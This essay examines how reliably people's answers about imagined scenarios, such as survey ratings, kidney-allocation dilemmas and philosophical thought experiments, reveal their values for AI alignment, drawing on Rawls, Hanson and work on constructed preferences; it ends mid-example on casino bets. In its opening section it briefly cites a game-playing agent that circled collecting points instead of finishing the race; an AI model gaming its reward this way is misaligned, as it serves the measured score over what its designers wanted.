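# How reliably judgements about imagined scenarios reveal human values for AI alignment

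## Imagined scenarios as a way of asking what people value

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in keeping with what people want and value. Most of this work is training, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) describes alignment as training a model until it behaves in line with human preferences and values. Someone first has to find out what people value, and a common method is to describe an imaginary situation and ask what should happen in it. The situation can be as small as a made-up question to a chatbot or as large as the fate of billions of people not yet born. How far the answers match the values people live by is partly a question for psychology and economics, and partly a question about what it means to value something.

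### Why developers need people's values

A machine that follows orders to the letter can do a lot of damage. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) gives the examples of King Midas, who was granted his wish that everything he touched turn to gold, and a program that learned to play the racing game CoastRunners for points, which went round in circles collecting them and never finished the race. A system that works quickly or alone will also meet situations for which nobody gave it an order.

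Gabriel lists six things that AI alignment could aim at: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, and values, meaning what an individual or society holds to be morally right. These can differ in ordinary life. Someone who tells an assistant to order another bottle of whisky has given an instruction and probably revealed a preference, but may be much better off without the bottle.

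A chatbot also has default behaviour, and whoever sets the defaults decides a good deal for everyone who uses it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gives this as a reason for asking the public about the Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave.

Researchers often don't say what they mean by human values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences in place of values. The people reading the papers agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defined value, so the 79% is rough, but even after a generous correction, most of the papers would still lack a definition.

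### Where imagined cases come in

The most direct use of imagined scenarios is to have people rate example outputs. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, showed each of them five to twenty invented prompts, and had them rank four possible replies to each prompt. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a further step, in which the same people scored criteria for a good reply from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). One invented user was a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead and wanted to know how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The criteria with positive scores included both a clear moral objection to discrimination and a neutral, non-judgemental tone, which would be hard to combine in one reply.

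Other researchers use pairwise dilemmas. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) had people choose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney.

Policy surveys ask people to imagine a future that a government or company might bring about. Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an exercise for OpenAI in which people compared pairs of endings to a sentence about what they wanted to ensure when making AI safe for the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) gathered preferences on Polis, an online deliberation platform, turned them into a "constitution" of written principles and trained a language model to follow it. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) had AI agents speak for people in a policy discussion, then asked those people whether the agent had represented them accurately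 and whether it had said things they would not say.

Philosophers use invented cases for a different purpose, to test a principle. They simplify a situation until one consideration decides it, and treat the reader's reaction as evidence. Gabriel, for example, asks whether a society may scapegoat an innocent person to avert violence. If that seems wrong even when it serves everyone's interest, then collective interest cannot be the only thing an AI should promote.

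Gabriel gives two reasons why watching what people do is not enough to learn what they value. Behaviour is reliable evidence only about choices that people meet in real life, and some of the choices that matter most morally, such as those in emergencies, are rare. The same behaviour can also have many explanations. A woman who takes the stairs every morning may care about her health, dislike lifts or want to avoid a colleague, and watching her will not show which. A researcher could ask her to imagine that the colleague also takes the stairs, so that she has to choose between her health and avoiding the colleague. However, she would only be saying what she would do, not doing it.

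### Some definitions

An *imagined-scenario judgement* is what a person says they would choose, or thinks is right, in a described situation they are not in. *Everyday values* are the priorities a person shows in what they regularly choose, do and endorse in familiar situations. The definition includes endorsement because a habit that someone regrets every time is poor evidence of what they value. *Value elicitation* is any procedure that draws out what people value, from a single survey question to a long interview.

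A *stated preference* is one that a person reports, while a *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from the person's actual choices. The economist Paul Samuelson pioneered the second approach in 1938 to study consumers. The distinction is less clear in AI training. Smart and colleagues trace the common practice of training on people's choices between two replies to revealed preference theory, and the rater's click is a real choice. But the rater is choosing which reply looks better for somebody else, often somebody fictional. The click therefore reveals how the rater judges replies, but it is closer to a stated preference about what the rater would want if they were the one asking.

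### Four kinds of remoteness

A scenario can be remote because it is unreal, so no patient will go without a kidney because of the respondent's choice. It can also be far off in time or place, or worded abstractly, as when an interviewer asks about "fairness" without saying who gets what. Finally, it can involve quantities beyond anyone's experience, such as a billion lives.

People tend to group the unreal, the distant, the abstract and the very large under the word "hypothetical", yet each occurs without the others. Saving for a pension is a real choice about a distant time. "How much does privacy matter to you?" is an abstract question about the person's life today. A health minister who orders sixty million doses of vaccine makes a real and urgent decision about a number no one can picture. The kidney dilemmas are unreal, but they involve only two patients, described in detail down to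 the number of drinks per day. *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010) proposes that distance in time, space, social relation or likelihood makes people think more abstractly, but this still treats distance and abstraction as separate things.

Keeping these problems separate matters for anyone who wants to improve a question, because fixing one can leave another in place. More detail makes a kidney case less abstract but no more real. If people receive or lose real money depending on their answers, those answers have consequences, but the people giving them still struggle to imagine a number as large as a billion.

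### Three tests of an answer

*Prediction* means checking whether the answer matches what the person does. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, ran such a test with 267 Americans and real money. Each person made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them, and then made 13 new choices. The researchers gave one copy of a language model the earlier choices and another copy the written instructions. The copy with the choices predicted 74% of the new ones, and the copy with the instructions predicted 71%. With only two of the earlier choices, the model predicted as well as it did with the instructions.

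That gap is small, and it may not come from the use of written instructions as such. When an AI wrote the instructions instead, the predictions were about as good as those from past choices, which suggests that people knew roughly what they wanted but described it badly. When people had to pick which of the two agents would act for them, they chose the better one no more reliably than chance. These results all concern small gambles, and views about who should get a kidney, or about moral principles, may be easier or harder to put into words than a taste for risk.

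Many studies report "accuracy" at predicting one judgement about an imagined scenario from another, which is easier than predicting conduct. Hitzig and colleagues found that their crowd's criteria predicted which reply a rater would prefer a little over 60% of the time, but the raters were again ranking replies to invented prompts. Even a very accurate prediction of this kind leaves open whether either judgement is related to how people act.

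*Consistency* means that a person gives the same answer when a question is reworded or repeated. It is the easiest property to test, since the researcher only has to ask again. People are inconsistent more often than one might expect. When Keswani and colleagues repeated some of their kidney cases, answers changed between 6% and 20% of the time.

*Endorsement* is whether the person would stand by the answer after reflection, with the relevant facts and time to think. *Prediction* instead compares the answer with what the person does, which can itself be a mistake. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that clicking on a link may neither benefit a person nor reflect their values. Endorsement is the hardest of the tests to carry out because nobody can observe the end of a person's reflection. Researchers can only give people information, time or company and ask again, which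 large surveys seldom do. OpenAI concedes that its participants judged each behaviour in isolation, without weighing principles against each other, and that better methods would allow more time for deliberation.

An answer can pass one of these tests and fail another. A father might say he would never ignore his children for a screen. He means it and says the same whenever anyone asks, but he looks at his phone through dinner most evenings. His answer is consistent and he endorses it, but it doesn't predict what he does. If he had said "I'd probably look at the phone", he would have predicted his behaviour correctly but been ashamed of the answer.

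Answers can also change because a respondent has changed her mind. Suppose she gives heavy drinkers lower priority for a kidney in the first week of a study, then comes to think of alcoholism as an illness and stops doing so in the second week. Her later answers may be the best available guide to her values, even though they contradict her earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow changes like this and ignore those caused by tiredness or inattention, but the two kinds of change look the same in a table of responses.

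An answer can pass all three tests and still leave doubt about what a person values. Gabriel borrows the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may reconcile themselves to having little. Such a person might ask for little, choose little, give the same answer for years and defend it on reflection. An outsider could still doubt that the answer shows what they would value in a fairer situation.

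### One person and her messages

Ruth, a hypothetical survey respondent, rates the importance of privacy to her as 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. The next question is whether a future household assistant may read her text messages so that it can plan her week better. She answers, "Yes, but ask me next time." A month later she installs a real assistant. When a box appears requesting access to her messages, she taps "always allow", and she never opens the settings again.

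Ruth's rating of 5 shows that she ranks privacy highly when it doesn't conflict with anything else, but it reveals little about what she means by the word. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that even values on which people seem to agree, such as truthfulness, cover conflicting definitions, and privacy is no more clearly defined. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, had American users of AI assistants choose between invented subscription plans. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, but only $2.97 to keep those conversations out of a model's training. If privacy, to Ruth, means that no stranger reads her messages, she can let software read them without contradicting herself.

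Her answer about the future assistant, which is a common one, shows how she trades privacy against convenience in one context. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 203 people how important privacy was to them and then had them set permissions for an imaginary assistant, which according to *PrivacySIM* (2026) belonged to the year 2049. For a text-messaging tool, 29% of the decisions were "always share", 51% were yes but ask again, and 12% were "never share". The answers varied greatly with context. People chose "always share" for 56% of entertainment requests and 22% of finance requests. The researchers asked about privacy first to make participants more careful, so the same people might have set laxer permissions if the questions had come in a different order. The researchers also built a model that predicted the permissions with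 85% accuracy, but nobody checked whether the permissions people set for the imaginary assistant matched their settings on a real one.

Ruth's own settings are the only one of her three answers that has consequences. They may show that convenience matters more to her than she admits, but they may equally show that she was in a hurry or thought the assistant would not work otherwise. Participants in the study by Wu and colleagues shared a piece of data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed that a tool needed it.

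Or she may not know what happens to her messages. More than 80% of the users in Zou's survey worried about the use of their conversation data, and about 60% did not know whether their assistant's maker trained on it. Those who knew used 0.34 more protective tools, out of five, than otherwise similar users who did not. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale went with 0.17 more tools, so going from the bottom of the scale to the top would add about 0.67, twice the difference that knowledge makes. Zou therefore goes too far in concluding that the problem is information and not preference, but ignorance could still explain what Ruth did.

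We can't tell from Ruth's three answers which of these explanations is right. If she saw a log of every message the assistant has read, she might be appalled and switch it off, in which case the 5 was the better guide to her values, or she might shrug and admit that she ticks 5 on everything, in which case her settings were the better guide. Both reactions are consistent with everything she has done so far. Even the log would help only someone who already thinks that her reaction to it should count for more than a month of contented use. That is a view about what values are, and no record of her behaviour can establish it. A developer has to take some such view anyway, because the three answers call for different behaviour. An assistant that followed the 5 alone might leave her messages unread, one that followed her answer about the future assistant would ask her each time, and one that followed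 her settings would read them all.

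## Considered judgement or everyday choice as the sign of a person's values

A developer who has Ruth's three answers could trust her survey rating, because she had time to think about it, or her settings, because they were the choice she actually made. Philosophers who reason from invented cases have done the most to defend the considered answer. The economist Robin Hanson makes one of the sharpest arguments for distrusting it, which is that people thinking about remote matters give their ideals too much weight.

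### Judgement under good conditions

The political philosopher John Rawls thought that some moral judgements deserve more trust than others. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he starts from *considered judgements*, those most likely to show our moral capacities without distortion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* sets out his conditions. The person must be able to reach the right decision, which requires reasonably good information. Her circumstances must allow it, so she shouldn't be frightened or upset. She must also want to get it right, which is doubtful if she stands to gain or lose by the result.

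An imagined case can meet these conditions better than a real one. Nobody bribes or threatens a person who is reading about two fictional patients, and neither patient is her relative. The lack of consequences is a weakness if the aim is to predict what she would do, but for Rawls it helps qualify her answer as a considered judgement, because it removes her self-interest. Not every survey answer is a considered judgement, though, because a tired rater on the twentieth made-up prompt of the afternoon also has nothing at stake and has no reason to think hard.

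Rawls also lets people discard judgements that they make with hesitation, which is harder to defend. The philosopher Joseph Raz objected that a description of someone's moral outlook should include their hesitant judgements. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person with far-right commitments who feels some pull towards equality but has little confidence in it. If he may keep only his confident judgements, he loses the ones that might have changed his mind.

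Considered judgements are only the starting point of the method that Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*. A person looks for general principles that would explain her judgements, and when a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises one of them until they agree. In the narrow version, she does little more than make her initial opinions consistent. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred but doubted anyone could ever complete, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and findings from psychology, economics and other fields.

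*Fanciful Examples* (Stoner and Swartwood, 2017) illustrates the process with a story by Alastair Norcross. Fred can enjoy chocolate only after taking an extract from the glands of tortured puppies, so he tortures puppies in his basement. Most readers think that Fred acts wrongly, but many of them also think that eating factory-farmed meat needs no justification. To resolve the apparent conflict, they can decide that Fred does nothing wrong, find a relevant difference between Fred and somebody who buys bacon, or change their minds about meat. Norcross wants them to change their minds about meat, but each reader has to decide for herself. She might have eaten factory-farmed meat for forty years without noticing the conflict, and a complete record of her meals would not have revealed it to anyone else.

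Invented cases also let a philosopher change one feature at a time. Dowding (2022), in *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory*, traces how this worked with the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 as one of a pair of cases. In one, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from a track with five workers onto a track with one. In the other, a judge can prevent deadly riots only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot expected readers to approve of the driver and condemn the judge, although each kills one person and saves several. Her explanation was that the driver will kill somebody whatever he does, while the judge would kill one person to bring aid to others.

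Judith Jarvis Thomson then replaced the driver with a bystander standing next to the switch. If the bystander does nothing, he kills nobody, so by Foot's reasoning he should leave the switch alone. Thomson thought he was allowed to throw it, and if she was right, Foot's explanation fails. No one could have made this comparison by watching people near real trams. The judgements are less reliable than the design of the comparison, since Thomson later changed her mind about the bystander.

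### Who does the reflecting

Some AI researchers have adopted Rawls's method. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) maps the method onto the training of a language model. People's rankings of model outputs count among the considered judgements, and a stable, defensible policy for the model is the equilibrium. The paper also describes these judgements as initial and often unrefined. That description is fair, but it weakens the comparison, because a rater who ranks four replies usually has no principle to test the ranking against and no chance to revise it. *Justice After Identity* (2026) gives preferences a smaller role, as evidence for alignment and not its final standard. It suggests that language models could help people reflect by offering counterexamples and pointing out inconsistent judgements.

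A developer also has to decide whose reflection counts. Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, recommends using the public's judgements about cases, because philosophers' principles influence their own reactions. The philosopher would still adjust the judgements and principles to fit each other. A company that collects ratings from the public and writes the principles itself is in much the same position, and may reach an equilibrium of its own that few of the raters would recognise as theirs.

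Critics have long doubted that reflective equilibrium leads to the truth. Richard Brandt objected that a person's confidence in a moral belief gives no reason to think it credible, so the method could produce beliefs that are consistent but false. This matters less when the question is what somebody values, because a settled conviction about privacy, for example, is part of a person's outlook whether or not it is correct. Rawls himself called his method "a kind of psychology".

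The same person could also reach several different equilibria, which is more worrying. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that the order and wording of cases influenced even professional philosophers' judgements, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Defenders of the method reply that someone who knows about such effects can allow for them, but the philosophers in the study were about as well placed to do so as anyone. Rawls also accepted that reflection might change a person's outlook radically. If someone could end up a Marxist or a Nietzschean depending on which book she reads first, she has no single set of reflective values for a researcher to find.

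### Cases too strange to imagine

Many philosophers who accept reflective equilibrium still distrust the stranger imaginary cases, such as those with ray guns or non-existent creatures. In *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?*, Elster (2011) rejects the complaint that such cases are irrelevant because moral principles exist to guide action in this world. But he agrees with critics that we can't apply our moral competence to a case we have failed to imagine properly.

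Kathleen Wilkes had made a related complaint in *Real People* (1988), about puzzles in which a person splits in two like an amoeba. Scientists running an experiment know roughly which background conditions they are holding fixed, but a reader of the amoeba story doesn't know how often people split, whether they expect it, or how marriage works in such a world. Readers will fill these gaps differently, and their reactions may depend on how they fill them.

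In reply, Stoner and Swartwood ask of any case, fanciful or not, whether readers can form a definite belief about it and stand by that belief after some reflection. In one of their examples, a seven-footed alien leaves its spaceship and asks the way to the nearest library because it wants to understand the television series *Ally McBeal*. Hardly anyone has trouble judging whether it is permissible to kill and eat the alien to see if it tastes good. They contrast this case with Derek Parfit's man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. Readers quickly conclude that he is irrational, but to judge him fairly they would have to imagine being someone whose concerns change at midnight, which is much harder than it looks. The same difficulty can arise with real lives, since most Americans today would struggle to take the perspective of a person born into slavery.

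This disagreement with Elster is smaller than it seems, since they all blame failures of imagination. They differ over how often strangeness causes those failures. Dowding, who defends imaginary cases in general, concedes that the more fantastic a story is, the less we can trust our reactions to it. Parfit's Tuesday man is the more troubling example for anyone who runs surveys, because a respondent who can't imagine a situation may still feel sure of her answer. She may tick a box at once, and her answer will look just like one from somebody who understood.

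### From the case to the world

A judgement about a clear imaginary case may still be a poor guide to a real one. Jonathan Dancy is a *particularist*: he thinks that there are few or no true moral principles and that a feature which matters in one situation may not matter in the same way in another. In *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics*, Dancy (1985) calls it "hopeless" to extract principles from an imaginary case and apply them to a real one. Jackson (2016) explains in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* that, on Dancy's view, cases give us only "reminders" of what can be important. A respondent comparing two strangers on a screen might give a lot of weight to a patient's drinking, while a doctor who knows that the patient began to drink when his daughter died might give it hardly any.

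James Wilson, in *Internal and External Validity in Thought Experiments* (2016), and Dowding both describe the worry in the language of experiments. An experiment has internal validity if what the researcher changed caused the result, and external validity if the result also holds outside the laboratory. Dowding applies this test to a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, suffer no harm and keep it secret for ever. A reader who accepts all this might conclude that they did nothing wrong. But real siblings couldn't know in advance that the contraception would work or that neither would ever talk, so Dowding puts the case's external validity at zero. He thinks one could say the same of any case with guaranteed outcomes.

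Physicists use unrealistic models too. The law of the lever assumes a rigid beam and no friction, and it works well enough because an engineer can estimate the error and correct for it. No one has a similar formula for correcting a moral judgement about an unrealistic case. Peter Singer argues that because you ought to save a child drowning in a shallow pond, even if it muddies your clothes, you also have a duty to help the world's poor. Dowding points out that if a child were drowning in the pond every day, you might do better to get a fence built. The judgement about one child still stands, but no one can work out from it how to divide their effort between rescues and fences.

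Defenders of imaginary cases answer that many of them don't have to transfer, because one counterexample, however odd, is enough to refute an inference that is supposed to hold without exception. In another story by Thomson, you wake up to find that music lovers have kidnapped you and connected your kidneys to a famous violinist, who will die unless you stay connected for nine months. If you may unplug yourself, then a right to life does not automatically include a right to use someone else's body.

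This is a good defence of Thomson, but a weaker one of value elicitation. People who ask the public about kidneys in order to design an allocation system want answers that hold for real patients, not a counterexample to an inference. Dancy and Wilson attack this use of imaginary cases.

### The case for watching what people do

Real choices come with their context included, which is one reason to prefer them. The economist's method of inferring preferences from behaviour rests on a consistency rule, the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. Suppose that a shopper buys basket *x* when she could have afforded a different basket, *y*. Then she should never buy *y* at prices at which she could afford *x*. If *p* stands for the prices on the first occasion and *q* for those on a later occasion when she buys *y*, and *p·x* means the cost of *x* at prices *p*, the rule is:

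if *p·y* ≤ *p·x*, then *q·x* > *q·y*.

An observer who sees a shopper obey this rule can infer which of the two baskets she ranks higher without asking her anything.

Choices also involve trade-offs that ratings leave out. Ruth can rate privacy a 5 without losing anything, but each time she refuses the assistant access to something, she gives up a little help. Her settings are therefore evidence of how much convenience she will trade for privacy. People may also know what they want without being able to put it into words, as the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang suggested.

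There is also a moral argument for respecting everyday choices. Anyone who overrules people's choices in favour of what they would choose after proper thought is claiming to know their minds better than they do. People have good reason to be suspicious when a company with a product to sell makes that claim.

### Hanson's argument about far values

Hanson adds a reason to expect answers about remote matters to err in a particular direction. Using construal-level theory, he calls concrete thinking about close things *near mode* and abstract thinking about distant things *far mode*. According to *Beware Far Values*, people emphasise basic values more, relative to practical constraints, in far mode than in near mode.

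Hanson then asks whether people get the balance right in near choices, such as whether to scratch your nose, what to eat for lunch or whether to hit the snooze button again. Near mode could in principle make us neglect our values in such choices, but he doesn't think we neglect them much. If near choices are about right, either basic values really are more important in far choices, or far mode exaggerates their importance. He sees no good reason why they should be more important, so he concludes that far mode exaggerates.

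Hanson sees the result in politics. People deciding whether to plant a garden this year think about the many details involved. A national policy depends on at least as many details, yet people often base their view of it on a single value they associate with it. Econlib (2009) quotes him making a similar point about people who find it too complicated to help a nearby beggar but think they understand distant societies: "Beware the easy confidence of advising worlds far from your knowledge or consequence."

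If people hold opposite values, their exaggerations partly cancel out. Some overstate how much they value freedom, others how much they value fighting crime, and the average may be reasonable. When nearly everyone shares a value, the exaggerations don't cancel, and Hanson thinks this is why societies buy far too much medicine, education and military defence. AI developers tend to look for principles with broad public support, and if Hanson is right, those may be the principles people exaggerate most.

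The weakest step in Hanson's argument is the claim about near choices. His readers complained that his examples were trivial and suggested more serious ones, such as whether to accept a bribe or join in when others are bullying someone. People often neglect their values in such situations, so near choices can't serve as the standard that shows far thinking to be biased.

Hanson could not find a reason to give values more weight in far choices, but another reader supplied one. Practical constraints are hard to predict when an event is a long way off, while people know their basic values equally well at any distance, so it makes sense to rely more on values. I might not know what rents or trains will be like in twenty years, but I know that I want to live near my children. This reply explains why values should play a larger part, but it doesn't justify the confidence that Hanson complains of,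 because someone who knows almost nothing about the constraints should hold her opinion tentatively.

Even if every step were sound, the argument would show only that people give ideals too much weight against practicalities, not that they don't hold those ideals. Ruth may overestimate what she would give up for privacy and still value it a good deal.

### Ideals as a way of looking good

In *A Tale Of Two Tradeoffs*, Hanson gives a separate argument for suspecting that people's ideals are partly for show. A social mind has to make good decisions and a good impression. It also has to ration its effort, so it thinks in detail about things that are close and likely and only roughly about the rest. Hanson observes that a decision about something close has consequences for the person who makes it, whereas an opinion about the distant future mainly affects what other people think of her. A simple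 solution to both problems is for detailed, near thinking to lean towards deciding well and for rough, far thinking to lean towards looking good.

Hanson proposes that the rough estimates of a mind concerned only with good decisions would equal, on average, the estimates it reached after adding details. If people's first guess at what they would give to charity is regularly higher than the figure they settle on after looking at their bills, something other than a lack of detail is pushing the first guess up. He thinks the mismatches between people's near and far thoughts are too strong and too patterned to be accidents. For instance, we say we care about people in the distant future, but we don't save money for them.

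In *Far is Hypocritical*, he also cites experiments in which participants in powerful roles judged other people's speeding and tax-dodging more harshly than their own. When they rolled dice in private for lottery tickets, they reported winning more than participants in less powerful roles did. This is good evidence that stern principles and lax conduct can go together. Other experiments he cites found that power leads people to think more abstractly, but the idea that abstract thinking explains the hypocrisy is his own guess.

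Hanson notes that people value particular foreign-born associates but oppose immigration. This example fits his theory less well than he suggests, because the far opinion is the less generous one. It might still impress an audience that admires loyalty to one's own country, but if both kind and harsh far opinions can look good, the theory becomes hard to test. A simpler explanation for many of the mismatches is that a mind with many parts has trouble keeping them consistent. In that case, a far answer may be badly informed without being an attempt to impress.

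Hanson (2023) later suggested another purpose for far thinking in *We See The Sacred From Afar, To See It The Same*. He argues that people view sacred things as if from a distance, even when they are close, so that everyone in a group will see them the same way. If he is right, a researcher who gets an abstract answer about something sacred would learn at least as much about the group's shared view as about the person who answered. Such answers could be much more useful for writing principles for the public than for building Ruth's assistant.

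To his credit, Hanson also collected findings that don't fit. In *Far Idealism Puzzles*, he defines ideals as abstract goals that we embrace in words, usually with pride, and lists six puzzles for the view that far thinking brings them out:

- People help more when they picture one particular person in need than when they picture a large group, although the group is the more abstract of the two.
- Schools encourage far thinking, and creativity belongs to far mode, yet schools reduce creativity.
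- People put off a task less when its wording is concrete. Participants who had three weeks to return a questionnaire were less likely to procrastinate if it made them think concretely.
- People make more indulgent choices for others than for themselves, even though others are further away.
- Power goes with far thinking, but lower-class participants in four studies were more generous, charitable, trusting and helpful than upper-class ones.
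- People care less about strangers, unlikely events and the distant future than about what is close to them.

Hanson's solution is that idealism depends on more than whether something is near or far. He admits that this isn't elegant, and it also makes the theory less useful. If other factors can outweigh distance or reverse its effect, a developer can't correct the answer to a remote question by a standard amount for idealism. For example, a kidney dilemma is hypothetical, which should make people more idealistic, but it also describes particular patients, which may stir the kind of sympathy people feel up close.

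### What everyday choices leave out

Weakness of will is the most familiar objection to inferring values from behaviour. Hanson's readers mentioned people who skip the gym, get drunk the night before an exam and never open a retirement account that their employer would contribute to. They also pointed out that people who foresee these lapses buy gym memberships, sign up for payroll deductions and hand their car keys to a friend. These are also actions, and people give up money or convenience to protect an ideal from their own later behaviour. So the advice to trust what people do over what they say doesn't settle which choices to trust. Hanson could reply that some people join a gym to impress others, but almost nobody else sees a payroll deduction. In *Near-Far Summary*, he credits far thinking with the self-control that makes civilisation possible, although he also thinks it makes us more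 deluded.

Habit makes it easy to overcount the evidence for a person's preferences. After a year, a log might contain thousands of occasions on which Ruth let the assistant read a message, all resulting from a single tap. An algorithm that treated each occasion as a fresh choice would infer her preferences with extreme confidence from almost no evidence.

An observer may also misread a choice because the person choosing sees the options differently, as when Ruth wrongly believes that the assistant needs her messages. Amartya Sen gives a subtler example in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A polite guest who won't take the last apple from a bowl will happily take an apple if there are two. An observer who considers only whether she gets an apple would conclude that she prefers nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second. She would explain that she was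 being polite if the observer asked, but the observer would then be relying on what she says as well as what she chooses.

Lack of means is the most serious of these objections when behaviour guides decisions about the poor. The weak axiom lets an observer rank only the baskets that the shopper could afford. If every quiet flat cost more than a tenant had, her living beside a motorway doesn't show that she prefers noise to quiet, or even that she doesn't mind the noise. In the notation above, *p·y* is greater than *p·x*, so her choice of *x* doesn't show how she ranks the two. A system that overlooked this would conclude that poor people care little for quiet, fresh food or free time, and might then offer them less of each.

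### Where the two sides part

The two sides disagree partly about what abstraction does to a judgement. A follower of Rawls can accept that people sound more principled about distant matters, and take this as a sign that self-interest has stopped interfering. Hanson would reply that they have also lost sight of the details that a good decision needs. Both could be true of the same answer, as when someone gives an opinion on taxes in a country she has never visited, with no stake in the matter and no knowledge of it. Experiments can help to settle whether abstract wording changes which values people express, or only how much attention they pay to the obstacles.

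The two sides also have different expectations of how well judgements will predict conduct. Hanson expects far answers to be poor guides to conduct, particularly when the burden of acting on them falls on the person who answers. A Rawlsian can accept some mismatch, because considered judgements are meant to give people grounds for criticising conduct, but can't ignore it altogether. David Lewis held that there is no real equilibrium if our official theories conflict with what we can't help thinking outside the philosophy room. If a man says he values honesty but lies whenever it suits him for years, it becomes hard to say in what sense he values it.

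Better data would not settle whether a person's answer or action shows their values when the two conflict. Suppose an official says in a survey that nobody should take bribes, and then takes one. Few people would conclude that his answer misrepresented his values. Now suppose a man says he would give a tenth of his income to the distant poor, but gives two per cent after going through his bills, and on reflection still thinks that was right. Here the action seems to be better evidence of his values. His answer had left out a relevant fact, his bills, while the official learned only how much he would gain from the bribe.

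That suggests, as a rule of thumb, trusting a person's action when it reflects something they overlooked in their answer, and trusting their answer when they acted only out of temptation. However, people disagree about which things are considerations and which are temptations. Ruth saves an hour a week by letting the assistant read her messages, and that hour could count as either.

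## The view that values are formed in the answering

Rawls and Hanson would look for Ruth's values in different places, but both assume that she already has some. A number of psychologists doubt this, at least for questions she has never considered. She may have had no opinion about a household assistant reading her messages until she answered the survey question, and a slightly different question might have led her to form a different opinion.

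The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), explains the idea with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, and the second says he calls them as they are. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." A *constructed preference* is like the third umpire's pitch, because the person forms it while answering instead of recalling one they already had.

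### Labile values

In *Knowing What You Want* (1988), a chapter first published in 1980, Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein call values that change easily *labile*. Researchers tend to assume that a careful question brings out an opinion without altering it, and this holds if the respondent has one. If she doesn't know what she wants, a confusing question adds random error to her answer, and a hint about the "correct" response pushes it in one direction. A question that presupposes clear and coherent views can also make her sound more extreme than she is. A bigger sample reduces only the random error.

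Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, sort the influences on an answer by the person, the thing she is evaluating, the way she has to respond and the surrounding context. Whoever asks the question has some control over all of these:

- The asker decides whom to approach and when. According to *Unstable values in lifesaving decisions* (2011), people's moods and ways of thinking affect the preferences they express.
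- The asker describes the options. Slovic gives the example of someone with $5,600 in the bank who loses a $100 bill. The loss hurts less if she compares $5,600 with $5,500 than if she thinks about the $100 by itself.
- The asker decides whether people choose, rate or name a price. *Unpacking privacy* describes an experiment in which people valued their personal information differently in an auction and in response to a take-it-or-leave-it offer.
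- The asker decides what comes first. An earlier question can bring certain beliefs to mind, set a standard of comparison or make people want to sound consistent.

Nobody can avoid these influences altogether, since every question needs some wording and some form of response.

### What an asker assumes

Fischhoff's *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991) opens with two real survey questions. One asks people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. The other asks them to recall the last time in the past month that they got tired easily, and to say what they would have paid to end the tiredness immediately. Most people have some idea how happy they are. Hardly anyone has considered what they would pay to be less tired one afternoon, but both questions still produce tidy data.

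Fischhoff describes a range of assumptions that researchers make about people's values. At one end is the assumption that people have *articulated values*, meaning a definite answer to every question. A researcher who believes this should word the question precisely, check that people understand it and otherwise avoid influencing their answers. If two equivalent wordings produce different answers, she should suspect that one of them is faulty.

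The view at the other end is that people have only a few *basic values*, such as health or fairness, and work out the rest when someone asks. If so, the asker should give them time, facts and arguments, and may need to help them see what their basic values imply. Varying answers would be unsurprising, because the same basic values can support several conclusions.

A middle position is that people have stable views on some questions and not on others. The asker then has to find out which questions people have stable views on, by asking each question in more than one way and accepting "I don't know" as an answer.

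Researchers who wrongly assume that people have articulated values will read too much into their answers, while those who wrongly assume that people have only basic values will read too little into them and may insist on helping a respondent who already knew what she wanted. Researchers may not notice that they have chosen either assumption. Burrows and Brown (1991), in *Eliciting Values In Health Services Research*, describe a similar range of assumptions in cognitive psychology, survey research, decision analysis and economics, and they doubt that researchers will recognise the limits of their own disciplines. AI developers may not recognise the limits of theirs either. When they ask people to rank four replies to an invented prompt, they assume that those people already have a ranking to report.

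### Two bets in a casino

Some of the best evidence for constructed preferences comes from gambles, which are much simpler than moral dilemmas. Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one experiment on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, using chips worth 25 cents each. Slovic gives a typical pair of bets:

- The safer bet offers an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
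- The long shot offers a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average:

safer bet: (11 × 12 − 1 × 24) / 12 = 9

long shot: (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12 = 9

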